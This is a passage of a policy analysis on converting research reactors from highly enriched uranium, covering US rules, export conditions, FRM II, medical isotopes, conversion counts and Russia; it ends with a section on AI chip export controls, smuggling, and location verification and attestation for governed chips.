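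Universities also feared lawsuits. A change of fuel could lead to public hearings, and several operators wrote that they could not afford to fight determined opponents. Some pointed to the recent closure of the reactor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The commission responded by making each conversion a government order. If anyone asked for a hearing, NRC staff would have to defend the order, and the operator would not have to take part.

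Two commissioners objected to how the funding condition treated companies. James Asselstine wrote that the commission had created a "loophole" through which commercial reactors might never have to convert. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, thought companies should convert without federal money if universities received it. The rule covered four commercial operators. General Electric's test reactor in California was still using HEU thirty years later because of a legal dispute over payments, which suggests that Asselstine's concern was reasonable.

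Converting university reactors depended heavily on funding. In 2004, GAO found that six university reactors that could have used existing LEU fuels were still running on HEU while their operators waited for money. The operators had been under a legal duty to convert for 18 years, but without funding they could meet it by sending a letter each year.

The rule also doesn't cover the largest users, ATR and HFIR, because it applies only to reactors that the NRC licenses and those two belong to the Department of Energy. The National Academies committee projected that they would use about 200 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, compared with 45 kilograms for the three unconverted reactors that the NRC regulates. Under the rule, the enrichment of those three reactors' fuel should be as close to 20 percent as possible. They still use 93 percent fuel because no manufacturer offers them a qualified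 fuel in between. The committee proposed a silicide fuel in 2016 that would have filled that gap.

In March 2008 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, petitioned for changes to the rule and related HEU regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied the petition (*Natural Resources Defense Council; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, 2010). In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium* still had its 1986 wording, including the funding condition.

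### The Schumer Amendment of 1992

Congress set stricter terms for foreign operators. The Schumer Amendment, named after Charles Schumer, then a member of the House of Representatives, became part of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1992) reproduces the text. The NRC may license an export of HEU for a research reactor, either as fuel or as a target for making isotopes, only if it determines that:

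1. no LEU fuel or target can be used in that reactor;
2. the recipient has given assurances that it will switch to LEU whenever a suitable fuel or target can be used;
3. the US government is actively developing such a fuel or target.

Under the American law, LEU "can be used" when the American conversion programme has qualified the fuel and it allows the large majority of current and planned experiments and isotope production to continue without a large percentage increase in the reactor's total operating cost. This test is stricter on operators than the international criteria of 1980, which allowed only marginal losses. An operator might lose a few experiments and pay somewhat more, and still have no right to HEU.

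The requirement to develop a replacement also binds the United States. If the government stopped work on a fuel for BR2 in Belgium, for example, the NRC could no longer license HEU exports to it. An end to fuel development was a real possibility when Congress passed the law, because the Department of Energy had requested only $300,000 for the conversion programme for fiscal year 1991, while the programme sought $15 million over five years to finish developing advanced fuels. The law gave foreign operators who needed HEU a reason to want the American research to continue.

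US exports of HEU fell to zero in 1995 and 1996. The amendment probably contributed, but exports had already dropped by about three quarters between 1978 and 1990. Reactors without a suitable LEU fuel could still receive HEU. The three conditions remain in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

### Petten

In 1995, three years after the amendment, HFR's Dutch operator still refused to convert the reactor, which was one of the best-known holdouts. The United States was then offering less than before, because its earlier programme for taking back used fuel had expired in 1988 for HEU and in 1992 for LEU. Operators who converted could not be sure that anyone would collect their used fuel.

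The United States resumed taking back spent fuel in May 1996. By 2004, the operator of the Petten reactor had agreed to convert it to low enriched uranium in exchange for take-back and a supply of American HEU until the conversion. Argonne National Laboratory's *RERTR program reduces use of enriched uranium in research reactors worldwide* (2006) reported in February 2006 that the conversion had begun.

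Export restrictions and take-back both mattered to this operator because it used so much fuel. Take-back better explains why its position changed after 1995, since the Schumer conditions had already been in force for years. But an operator may hold out until its stock of fuel runs low, so the export restrictions could still have been a cause. In principle, the operator could also have bought HEU from Russia, as the Euratom Supply Agency, which arranges purchases of nuclear material for the European Union, did for a new reactor in Germany during the same period. Finding another country to take used American fuel would have been harder.

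### FRM II

That reactor was FRM II, which the Technical University of Munich built at Garching. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to persuade Germany to redesign it for LEU, but the designers kept HEU. They used the American programme's silicide fuel with 93 percent enriched uranium, which allowed an unusually compact core. The reactor started up in 2004.

An American licence would have required the university to promise to switch to LEU as soon as a suitable fuel existed. The university used Russian uranium, so it did not need the licence. American take-back of used fuel gave it no incentive to convert either, because Germany plans to store FRM II's used fuel at its own site in Ahaus.

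Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, and Alan Kuperman warned in 1995 about the effect on other reactors. They argued that operators accepted the drawbacks of conversion because everyone else had to, and that keeping it that way required a ban on new HEU reactors. According to the National Academies, FRM II was the only new HEU reactor of significant power to start up after 1978. Most countries therefore kept to the principle, but FRM II competed for scientists with reactors that had given up some of their flux.

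Pressure from within Germany led to a different condition in FRM II's 2003 operating licence. The reactor had to convert by the end of 2010 to fuel enriched to no more than 50 percent, which is still HEU, provided that a suitable fuel was available. The Technical University of Munich missed the date, and its *Facts on research and implication of the conversion* attributes this to the lack of a qualified fuel after the uranium-molybdenum powder failed its tests.

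The environmental group Bund Naturschutz sued to stop the reactor from using HEU, and a Bavarian court ruled against it in June 2024. According to MLZ, the research centre at the reactor, the licence required conversion only once the new fuel was "developed, qualified, and industrially available", and the court found that it was not. The Technical University of Munich's *Confirmed in last instance FRM II legally in operation* reports that Germany's highest administrative court then rejected an appeal. The condition gives the university little reason to hurry, because it can lawfully keep using HEU until the new fuel is ready.

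A third agreement between Bavaria and the federal government, made in 2020, required the university to submit a complete licence application for the conversion by the end of 2025. The university says it applied as planned. *Forschungsreaktor in Bayern*, an article in the Berlin newspaper taz that is openly critical of the university, cites the state government's reply to a Green member of the Bavarian parliament. It reports that the university sent only a brief letter without the technical documents, and that the state government would not give a timetable. Both accounts could be accurate, since a letter can open a licensing procedure, but regulators cannot assess a new core without technical documents.

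The university has made more progress on the fuel. In November 2022 its calculations showed that FRM II could run on LEU, and in 2023 it chose the uranium-molybdenum foil. It expects to keep the outer shape of the fuel element and to lose at most 10 percent of the neutron flux, averaged over all instruments. The Technical University of Munich (2025) announced that foil plates made by the French company Framatome had withstood two cycles of irradiation in BR2.

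Framatome has since made two plates at the final dimensions, using depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. According to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026), it will next build an LEU test assembly for irradiation in 2028. The university estimates that irradiation and cooling will take about a year and the examination another one or two. Licensing and production of the first core would follow. *Sechs Jahre Stillstand am Forschungsreaktor Garching*, in the Munich newspaper Abendzeitung, gives the early 2030s as the expected date for the new fuel, which leaves little time to recover from another failure.

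FRM II has been idle since 2020, so it is not currently using any HEU. The shutdown was first due to the pandemic and later to technical problems, including a long wait for a replacement central channel, which holds the fuel element. The university ordered the part in 2013 and expected it in 2014. The Greens in the Bavarian parliament want the reactor to stay shut until it has fuel enriched to 50 percent or less.

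### Medical isotopes

Producers of molybdenum-99 also use HEU in small pieces called targets, which are separate from the reactor's fuel. They place the targets in a reactor for a few days, then dissolve them and extract the molybdenum. Only about 3 percent of the uranium-235 is used up, so the waste is still highly enriched, and its radiation barrier fades within a year or two. By the mid-1990s the largest producer, MDS Nordion in Canada, needed as much HEU for targets each year as some high-flux reactors needed for fuel.

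The Schumer Amendment covered targets as well as fuel. In 2005 Congress relaxed it with the Burr Amendment, which eased HEU exports to Canada and Europe for making medical isotopes. American hospitals depended on imported molybdenum-99, so refusing to export HEU might have cut off their supply.

The exception also reduced the pressure to convert. When the National Academies reviewed the subject a few years later, all four large producers were still using HEU targets. Argentina's atomic energy commission, a smaller producer, had switched to LEU in 2002. It relied heavily on Argonne's advice and had a commercial reason to switch, because it wanted to sell its LEU process to other countries.

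Congress reversed course in the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which supported production in the United States without HEU and banned HEU exports for medical isotopes after seven years, with a possible extension if supplies ran short. In *NRC Commission Meeting on the Research and Test Reactors Regulatory Program* (Dix, 2024), Joanie Dix of the NNSA reported that the United States had ended these exports and that all major producers had switched to LEU.

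A fixed date probably helped, because producers could plan for it and knew that their competitors faced the same change. But engineers had also spent years developing LEU targets. The NNSA was offering American companies money, technical help and leased uranium, and offering to take back their waste, although Dix reported that the companies were still struggling to find private finance.

### The complaint about American conduct

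Foreign operators had good grounds to reply that the United States was asking them to do what it had not done itself. From about 1983, the Department of Energy planned a large new HEU-fueled research reactor, the Advanced Neutron Source. The Clinton administration pushed for an LEU design in 1993, the same year it began pressing Germany about FRM II. The department cancelled the project in 1995, mainly because of its cost.

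American officials disagreed about how much converting domestic reactors would influence foreign operators. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was preparing its 1986 rule, the State Department told it that domestic conversions might have "some marginal effect" on negotiations with those operators. The department also saw no significant nonproliferation benefit in converting reactors with lifetime cores, which made up 16 of the 28 facilities the rule might affect. The commission went ahead, partly for the symbolic value and partly because conversion would reduce the risk of theft at home.

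Most of the American university reactors have since converted, but the high-performance reactors, including those at MIT and the University of Missouri, still use weapon-grade fuel. The Technical University of Munich defends FRM II by listing eight high-performance reactors outside Russia that run on HEU, five of them American, and points out that no reactor of this kind has ever converted. The US government can answer that it applies the same rule to everyone, since no operator, American or foreign, has to convert before a suitable fuel exists. This is a fair answer for ATR or MITR, although American mismanagement caused part of the fuel's delay. It is weaker for FRM II, whose designers chose HEU before the reactor was built.

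The Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, a newer project at Idaho National Laboratory, is harder to defend. It is a small test reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt, which the Department of Energy is developing with private partners, including Southern Company and TerraPower. In 2023 Kuperman and other nonproliferation specialists objected to plans to fuel it with more than 600 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, more than two years' supply for all the American research reactors that still use HEU. They feared that other countries would cite the project to justify their own HEU projects.

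The project's backers argue that HEU allows a much smaller and cheaper experiment, and that commercial reactors of this type would run on HALEU. Designers of research reactors also cited size and cost when they chose HEU in the 1960s, as did FRM II's designers in the 1990s. The objection to using HEU concerns the precedent, which remains even though a short experiment at a guarded federal laboratory in Idaho carries less risk of theft than a reactor on a campus.

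KIVI-TV's *Idaho lab produces first fuel for fast molten salt reactor* reports that the laboratory has begun full-scale production of the experiment's fuel salt, in 18-kilogram batches, and that the reactor could start as soon as 2030. Switching to HALEU becomes more expensive with each batch produced.

It is hard to say how much American conduct has harmed the conversion programme. Operators who refused to convert usually had practical reasons, such as a large stock of HEU or the price of a new core, and might have refused anyway. FRM II's designers wanted a compact core and could buy the HEU for it. They could cite American conduct in their defence, but there is little sign that it changed their decision.

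### Separating pressure from the offer

The American universities provide the clearest evidence of how funding affected conversion. Their legal duty to convert stayed the same from 1986, but the funding was intermittent. Reactors converted when the Department of Energy paid, and six waited until after 2004 because it did not. The rule alone was not enough. It is less certain whether money alone would have been enough, because every operator who received it also had a duty to convert. The six operators did tell GAO that they would convert if the government paid, which suggests that they needed little legal pressure.

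Export conditions give suppliers almost no leverage over reactors that rarely need fuel, such as the Chinese-built miniature reactors and Kyoto's critical assembly. Their operators agreed to convert when they received new cores and technical help, although the conversions took many years to arrange. Governments may also have applied diplomatic pressure, for example at the Nuclear Security Summits, but a threat to withhold fuel cannot explain these conversions.

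There is less evidence that pressure alone works. Between 1992 and 1996 the United States had its strictest export law and no take-back programme for used HEU fuel, and Petten's operator still refused to convert. It agreed after take-back resumed. The National Academies call take-back operators' only tangible incentive in the programme's first 26 years, apart from their wish to support its aims. But one operator's refusal over a few years does not prove that export limits were useless. Without them, the operator could have kept buying HEU indefinitely, and take-back might not have persuaded it to convert.

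BR2 and FRM II have faced different conditions. BR2 gets American HEU, so its operator has to promise to convert. gHale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (September 2026) reported that the operator had submitted a safety assessment for LEU to the Belgian regulator. FRM II runs on Russian HEU, and its operator has reportedly sent only a letter. One would expect this difference if export conditions work, but converting BR2 is also technically easier because it can use a less dense fuel than FRM II, which needs the foil.

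A better test would compare similar reactors that received the same offer, some dependent on American HEU and others not. The Russian-supplied reactors come closest to allowing this comparison. None converted before 2004, while 38 American-designed reactors did. But for much of that time the Russian-supplied reactors also had no suitable LEU fuel, and the return of used fuel to Russia had not begun, so the operators who were free of American pressure had also received less of the American offer.

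## What the conversion count includes and which reactors remain

On 1 December 2025 the NNSA announced that the Department of Energy had converted or verified the shutdown of 111 HEU reactors since 1978. The latest was Kyoto University's critical assembly. The NNSA's July 2026 newsletter still linked to that announcement.

Far fewer than 111 reactors have switched to LEU. NNSA's earlier announcement, *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*, gave a total of 108 that included facilities producing medical isotopes. Kyoto University's assembly also seems to account for two of the 111. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA and Japan converted 110th research reactor and facility together* (2024) reported a conversion there the same year that one of the assembly's three cores switched to silicide fuel. The other two cores were counted as number 111 a year later.

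### When a reactor enters the total

According to the National Academies, the programme counts a reactor as converted once its operator has loaded at least one LEU assembly. Since operators can change the fuel gradually, HEU can stay in the core for years after the reactor is counted. The used HEU may remain in storage for several more years.

The University of Michigan's Ford reactor was the programme's demonstration project. Its operators loaded the first LEU in 1981, and under the present counting rule the number of HEU reactors fell by one that year. No more HEU arrived after December 1981, which was a gain. But the full change of fuel took three years, and the used HEU stayed on campus until October 1987, when it went to the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The National Academies committee judged that the threat from this fuel had stayed much the same for almost six years.

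The rule probably affects the dates of conversions more than the total. The committee listed nine reactors that converted between 2009 and 2014 and described all nine as fully converted, so unfinished projects did not inflate the figure for those years.

### Shutdowns in the total

The programme also counts HEU reactors that have closed. The National Academies give separate figures for 2004 to 2014:

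| Period | Converted worldwide | Shut down worldwide | Converted in Russia | Shut down in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009–2014 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 7 |

Conversions fell from 3.6 a year in the first period to 1.5 in the second, although the combined total grew almost as fast, by 4.3 reactors a year compared with 4.8. By 2009 many of the reactors that could use existing fuels had already converted. The remaining reactors needed a new fuel or faced political, legal or financial obstacles.

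Closing a reactor ends its demand for HEU, but very few of the closures resulted from any effort to reduce HEU use. Some reactors had become obsolete or had no work left to do, and some owners closed theirs to save money.

Two of the 17 closed reactors were on the Russian icebreaker *Rossiya*. The National Academies committee left icebreaker reactors out of its list of civilian research reactors. The two closures therefore raised the programme's total without reducing the number of research reactors that used HEU.

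GTRI, which took over the programme in 2004, included closed reactors in its totals, which RERTR had not done. Part of the apparent acceleration after 2004 therefore came from this change in counting.

HEU can stay at a closed reactor for decades. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor shut down in the early 1990s. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (May 2026) reported that specialists from the NNSA, Venezuela and the IAEA had removed the last 13.5 kilograms of uranium. The National Academies committee thought a closure should count towards reducing HEU only once all the HEU had left the site.

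### SAFARI-1 and South Africa's HEU

South Africa kept a much larger stock of HEU after converting its only research reactor, the 20-megawatt SAFARI-1 at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. The United States supplied the reactor's original HEU but stopped in the mid-1970s because of apartheid and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme. South Africa then produced its own HEU for the reactor and for seven weapon cores. After dismantling the weapons, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and assigned much of its HEU to SAFARI-1, according to *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015).

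The government announced the conversion in July 2005. According to the ministry's press release, as summarised in a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, the remaining HEU would be used to produce medical isotopes, and conversion would allow this production to continue for longer. Albright adds that isotopes were becoming a lucrative business and that senior officials had argued for conversion to save HEU for isotope production. South Africa therefore converted its reactor partly to keep its HEU for another use.

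The SAFARI-1 reactor's conversion was complete in June 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *US-origin HEU returned from South Africa*. The National Academies committee's list of reactors converted since 2009 omits SAFARI-1, so the programme had presumably counted it as converted in 2008, when it began changing fuel.

Albright estimated that South Africa still had 700 to 750 kilograms of HEU at the end of 2014, including about 220 to 250 kilograms of fresh material enriched to 80 or 90 percent. The seven weapon cores had contained 385 kilograms, so the fresh HEU would have been enough for about four weapons of the same kind. Most of the remaining HEU was in used fuel or the remains of isotope targets.

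South Africa does not publish its civilian HEU holdings, so all figures for them are estimates. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), an American research centre, put the stock at 610 to 760 kilograms at the end of 2003. The ranges overlap, although their dates are eleven years apart. A reactor destroys only a small part of the HEU it uses, and the rest moves from the fresh stock to the used stock.

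The United States has recovered very little of South Africa's HEU. A shipment in August 2011 contained the last HEU of American origin. It weighed 6.3 kilograms, less than 1 percent of Albright's estimate for the whole stock. In 2011 a Department of Energy official expected South Africa to send another 770 used fuel elements in 2012 and 2013, but they had not left by late 2014.

In March 2015 a South African minister said the government would not hand over its HEU because doing so would amount to admitting that South Africa could not be trusted as a producer and safe custodian of the technology, according to the Institute for Global Dialogue's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country* (2015). Offering payment or new fuel would not address this objection.

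In Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024), Gwede Mantashe, the minister responsible for mineral resources, confirmed that South Africa's stock of HEU still existed but said that its enrichment was classified. An undated parliamentary reply on the People's Assembly website says that South Africa has neither diluted the HEU nor sent it to the United States, and that the IAEA monitors it remotely around the clock and sends inspectors.

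Albright suggested that South Africa exchange its fresh HEU for LEU from the United States or France, which would save it the cost of diluting the HEU. But SAFARI-1 did not need an exchange to get LEU, because South Africa could already buy it. In 2012 the United States had approved the export of 975 kilograms of American LEU for the reactor's fuel and isotope targets.

### Kilograms removed

Besides counting reactors, the US government publishes the amount of weapon-usable material that it has removed from other countries or whose disposal it has confirmed. The National Academies divide the total at the end of 2014 by origin:

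| Origin | Removed by end of 2014 | Further removals planned | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU from the United States | 1,264 kg | 447 kg | 2019 |
| HEU from Russia | 2,121 kg | 404 kg | 2020 |
| Other HEU and plutonium | 1,825 kg | 1,431 kg | 2022 |

These figures add up to 5,210 kilograms removed and 2,282 planned, a total of about 7,490. The amount removed had reached nearly 6,500 kilograms by April 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material Minimization* (2018). The NNSA put it at nearly 7,275 kilograms in an announcement made after April 2022. If the plan did not change, then by 2022 the government had removed almost all the material it intended to remove.

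World Nuclear News put the total amount of American-origin HEU returned at 1,249 kilograms in August 2011. The total had risen by only about 15 kilograms by the end of 2014, and some operators were putting off their shipments during that period.

The Department of Energy described its 6,500 kilograms as enough for about 260 weapons, or one for every 25 kilograms. This total is a better guide to the danger than the number of reactors, but it does not precisely measure what conversion achieved. It includes plutonium and material unconnected with any conversion, and it combines fresh HEU with used fuel. The return programmes did not cover several tonnes of material abroad.

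Little of the world's HEU is within the programme's reach. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them, and countries without nuclear weapons held only about 4 tonnes. The 7.3 tonnes removed are less than 1 percent of the world's stock, but almost twice what countries without nuclear weapons still have. These comparisons are rough because the removals also include used fuel and plutonium.

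The US government also counts countries it has cleared of HEU. By April 2020 there were 33, plus Taiwan, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). The Department of Energy considers a country cleared when less than one kilogram remains, so Ukraine could qualify in 2012 although its scientists had kept a small amount for research. This threshold seems reasonable, since a kilogram is far too little for a weapon.

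### The measures recommended in 2016

The National Academies committee recommended that the programme add five figures to its annual reports:

1. the number of conversions in progress, with at least one LEU assembly in the core;
2. the number completed, which would require all fresh and used HEU to have left the site;
3. separate totals for converted and closed reactors;
4. the reduction in HEU fuel held at reactor sites, including closed ones, as a result of the programme;
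5. the reduction in weapon-grade fuel shipped to reactors that year as a result of the programme.

The committee accepted that governments might not want to publish the HEU stocks at individual sites, so the programme could publish combined figures. Under these rules, the Ford reactor's conversion would have counted as in progress until 1987. SAFARI-1's would still have counted as in progress at the end of 2014, because its used HEU fuel had not left.

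The fourth and fifth figures would cover different kinds of reactor. Converting the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho would greatly reduce HEU shipments. Converting a critical assembly would hardly affect shipments, but removing its old fuel could greatly reduce the HEU held at reactor sites. Each would count as one reactor in the total of 111.

The NNSA's announcement of December 2025 still combined conversions and closures in a single number.

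### Russia at home and abroad

In 2016 Russia had 32 civilian research reactors that used HEU, more than 40 percent of the world's total. About half were critical or subcritical assemblies, which may have hundreds or thousands of kilograms of lightly irradiated fuel on site, according to the National Academies.

The Soviet Union decided early on not to convert its domestic reactors. It already had nuclear weapons, so it saw no proliferation risk in its own civilian HEU. The committee partly agreed, noting that, apart from the risk of theft, conversion does more good in countries without nuclear weapons. But theft is the main danger in Russia. Russian authorities preferred to guard the HEU at the reactors, and their confidence in the guards made conversion seem less urgent.

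Money was also an obstacle to conversion. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, was moving its research funds towards projects it could sell, and the committee expected LEU fuel to cost more than the existing HEU fuel. Reactor operators and users also resisted, as they did in other countries.

Starting in 2012, American and Russian scientists studied converting six Russian reactors. One of them, Argus at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, was converted in 2014. The scientists found that some of the others could also be converted. The committee concluded that, with enough money and political support, most of Russia's remaining reactors could be converted without losing performance.

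Six facilities were exceptions. Four were the high-flux reactor SM-3, the PIK reactor, and a critical assembly for each. The other two, RBT-6 and RBT-10/2, could technically run on LEU, but they use partly spent fuel from SM-3 to get more energy out of it. SM-3 could not convert without losing performance, and Russia had no plans to change this arrangement. Rosatom also wanted to use the RBT reactors to produce much more molybdenum-99 for export.

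Cooperation between the United States and Russia collapsed in 2014 as relations worsened. Rosatom would no longer accept American money for work outside its own main priorities. The Department of Energy and Congress stopped funding conversions in Russia, and the department suspended contacts between scientists at its laboratories and their Russian counterparts. The two sides had planned to convert four more Russian reactors together but put the work on hold.

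Russia treated reactors it had supplied to other countries very differently. By 2016, nearly all civilian reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel had converted, and most of their HEU had gone back to Russia. Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan* reports that the United States and Russia had returned more than 2,200 kilograms since 2002 and cleared 11 countries of Russian-origin HEU. Some of this work continued even as cooperation inside Russia ended. In December 2014, 37.3 kilograms went back to Russia from Kazakhstan.

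Russian manufacturers could sell LEU fuel abroad and were developing a denser uranium-molybdenum version, mainly for export, with possible customers in the Netherlands, Poland and Kazakhstan. Russia had no near-term plans to use this denser fuel to convert its own reactors. Its engineers could convert reactors, but the government had more reason to have them do this abroad, where conversion brought in customers and removed HEU from countries without nuclear weapons.

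The National Academies committee thought foreign buyers of medical isotopes might have some influence on Russia. If they insisted on isotopes made only with LEU, Rosatom would have a commercial reason to convert the reactors that produce medical isotopes. The committee saw little else the United States could do to change Russia's priorities.

### Unconverted reactors elsewhere

In the United States and western Europe, most of the remaining HEU reactors are high-performance reactors waiting for a new fuel. General Electric's test reactor in California is an exception. The National Research Council noted in 2012 that an existing type of LEU fuel appeared suitable, but that manufacturers needed more research before they could make it for this reactor. A legal dispute between the company and the Department of Energy was also an obstacle, but the National Academies report that it prevented payments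 only "until recently".

The same assessment covered TREAT, an American test reactor that was shut down at the time. In 2012 TREAT also seemed able to use an existing type of LEU fuel. By 2016 the Department of Energy was preparing to restart the reactor with HEU, and the plans to convert it required a new type of fuel. Early judgements that a reactor can convert are therefore not always reliable.

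Kazakhstan has not converted its IGR research reactor and is still developing fuel for it. Piani (2013), writing about SAFARI-1's conversion, cited Kazakhstan as a case where the operator was willing to convert but national or international restrictions might prevent it. The country has since eliminated its last unirradiated HEU, according to Radwaste Solutions' *NNSA assists in removal of HEU from Kazakhstan* (2020).

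Work on converting the IGR reactor continued in 2026. *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, 2026) describes a January meeting with American officials and Argonne engineers, at which Kazakh engineers presented experimental fuel assemblies and full-size graphite blocks containing LEU. The participants also visited the Ulba Metallurgical Plant to discuss industrial-scale production. They planned further calculations of how small variations in the fuel would affect the reactor. The centre gave no date for conversion.

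North Korea has refused to discuss conversion. The National Academies committee could not establish how many civilian research reactors the country had or what condition they were in.

Some of the small Chinese-built reactors probably still use HEU as well. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* lists Ghana and Nigeria among the countries where the IAEA has supported conversions or the return of HEU, but not Iran, Pakistan or Syria. The list also includes Jamaica, whose operator could not afford new fuel in 2004.

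### How many still use HEU

The latest available count is 72 civilian research reactors running on HEU. World Nuclear News attributes this figure to the IAEA, along with totals of 71 reactors converted and 28 shut down. The article is undated, but the count must be several years old because the converted and shut-down reactors add up to 99, well below the present 111.

The figure of 72 reactors still using HEU may be older than the article. Experts brought together by the IAEA and the National Academies also arrived at 72 in 2015, when the programme had counted 90 reactors as converted or closed. Nine more had converted or closed by the time the article appeared, but the reported number still using HEU had not changed, so the IAEA may have repeated the earlier figure. The 2015 figure was itself uncertain because, according to the National Academies, not every country had an expert at the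 meeting.

A rough update subtracts the reactors that have entered the total since 2015:

72 − (111 − 90) = 51

The figure of 51 assumes that all 21 additions came from the list of 72 and that each was a separate reactor. Kyoto's assembly was probably counted twice, and some of the other additions may have been isotope facilities, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

The answer also depends on which reactors count as research reactors. IPFM's *Facilities* includes prototypes and training reactors for naval propulsion, as well as fast reactors that use HEU. In 2014 the American programme had 200 reactors on its list, after adding some with defence uses, and had dealt with 88 of them, or 44 percent. The narrower civilian list gave 90 out of 162, or 56 percent.

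The programme has since slowed. It added 21 reactors in the eleven years to December 2025, compared with 26 in the six years from 2009 to 2014. At about two a year, the remaining 50 or so would take another 25 years. In 2015 the official aim was to finish by 2035, but the National Academies already considered that date highly uncertain, mainly for non-technical reasons.

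## AI chips with built-in governance mechanisms as the replacement

Reactor operators who converted received a fuel that engineers had already tested. In a chip exchange, the replacement would be a governed chip, an AI chip with a working mechanism that lets an outside party verify or limit its use. The mechanism could be in the chip itself, in its firmware (the built-in software that starts it and runs its basic functions) or in the server around it. Manufacturers already sell chips with some of these mechanisms, but others exist only as designs.

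### What happens to a chip after its sale

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that US regulators had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after export.

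Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology about how smugglers get AI chips. Chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China, with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) found that chips also reach China through purchases by universities.

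Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in China. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from detected cases.

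A chip's owner can also rent it to someone else over the internet without moving it, and outsiders may learn what it was used for only afterwards, if at all. In November 2026 the American researcher Will Depue published a way to tell which type of GPU a developer used to start training a model. Training begins with pseudorandom numbers whose arrangement depends on the GPU, and traces of them can survive in the finished model. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that Depue found traces of Blackwell, a recent Nvidia generation that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. His method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But it works only on published models, and it cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one rented in another country.

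The US government's main concern is smuggling, but some researchers also want countries to be able to verify agreements on AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ways to detect secret data centres and training runs above an agreed size. A chip without governance mechanisms is a problem for verification in any country, including the United States, because inspectors who find it cannot tell what it has been used for.

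### Location checks by signal delay

Two reports published in January 2024 shaped much of the later work. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that chip makers extend their existing security features so that regulators could verify how AI chips were used. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from RAND, another American research organisation, examined licences that expire and limits on which chips can work together. Since then, companies and lawmakers have paid most attention to a simpler mechanism that only checks a chip's location.

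A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The delay gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the server:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

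Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. If a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur were really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds. It would take about 25 through optical fibre, which carries signals at two thirds of the speed of light. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

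Even small delays in the network or the chip blur the result. An extra third of a millisecond adds about 30 kilometres in fibre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's estimate of the accuracy as about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres, at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it cannot identify a building and is less useful near a border. The method also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an American think tank.)

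CSET compared signal-delay checks with in-person, postal and video inspections, and with inventory software. It also considered satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal-delay checks and in-person inspections met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. It still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

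### Signed reports from the chip

A chip can also use its secret key to sign a report about itself, a process that engineers call attestation. In *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a post about its monitoring service, Nvidia describes how this works:

1. A program on the server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements, using certificates that trace back to Nvidia.
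3. The program sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values it expects.
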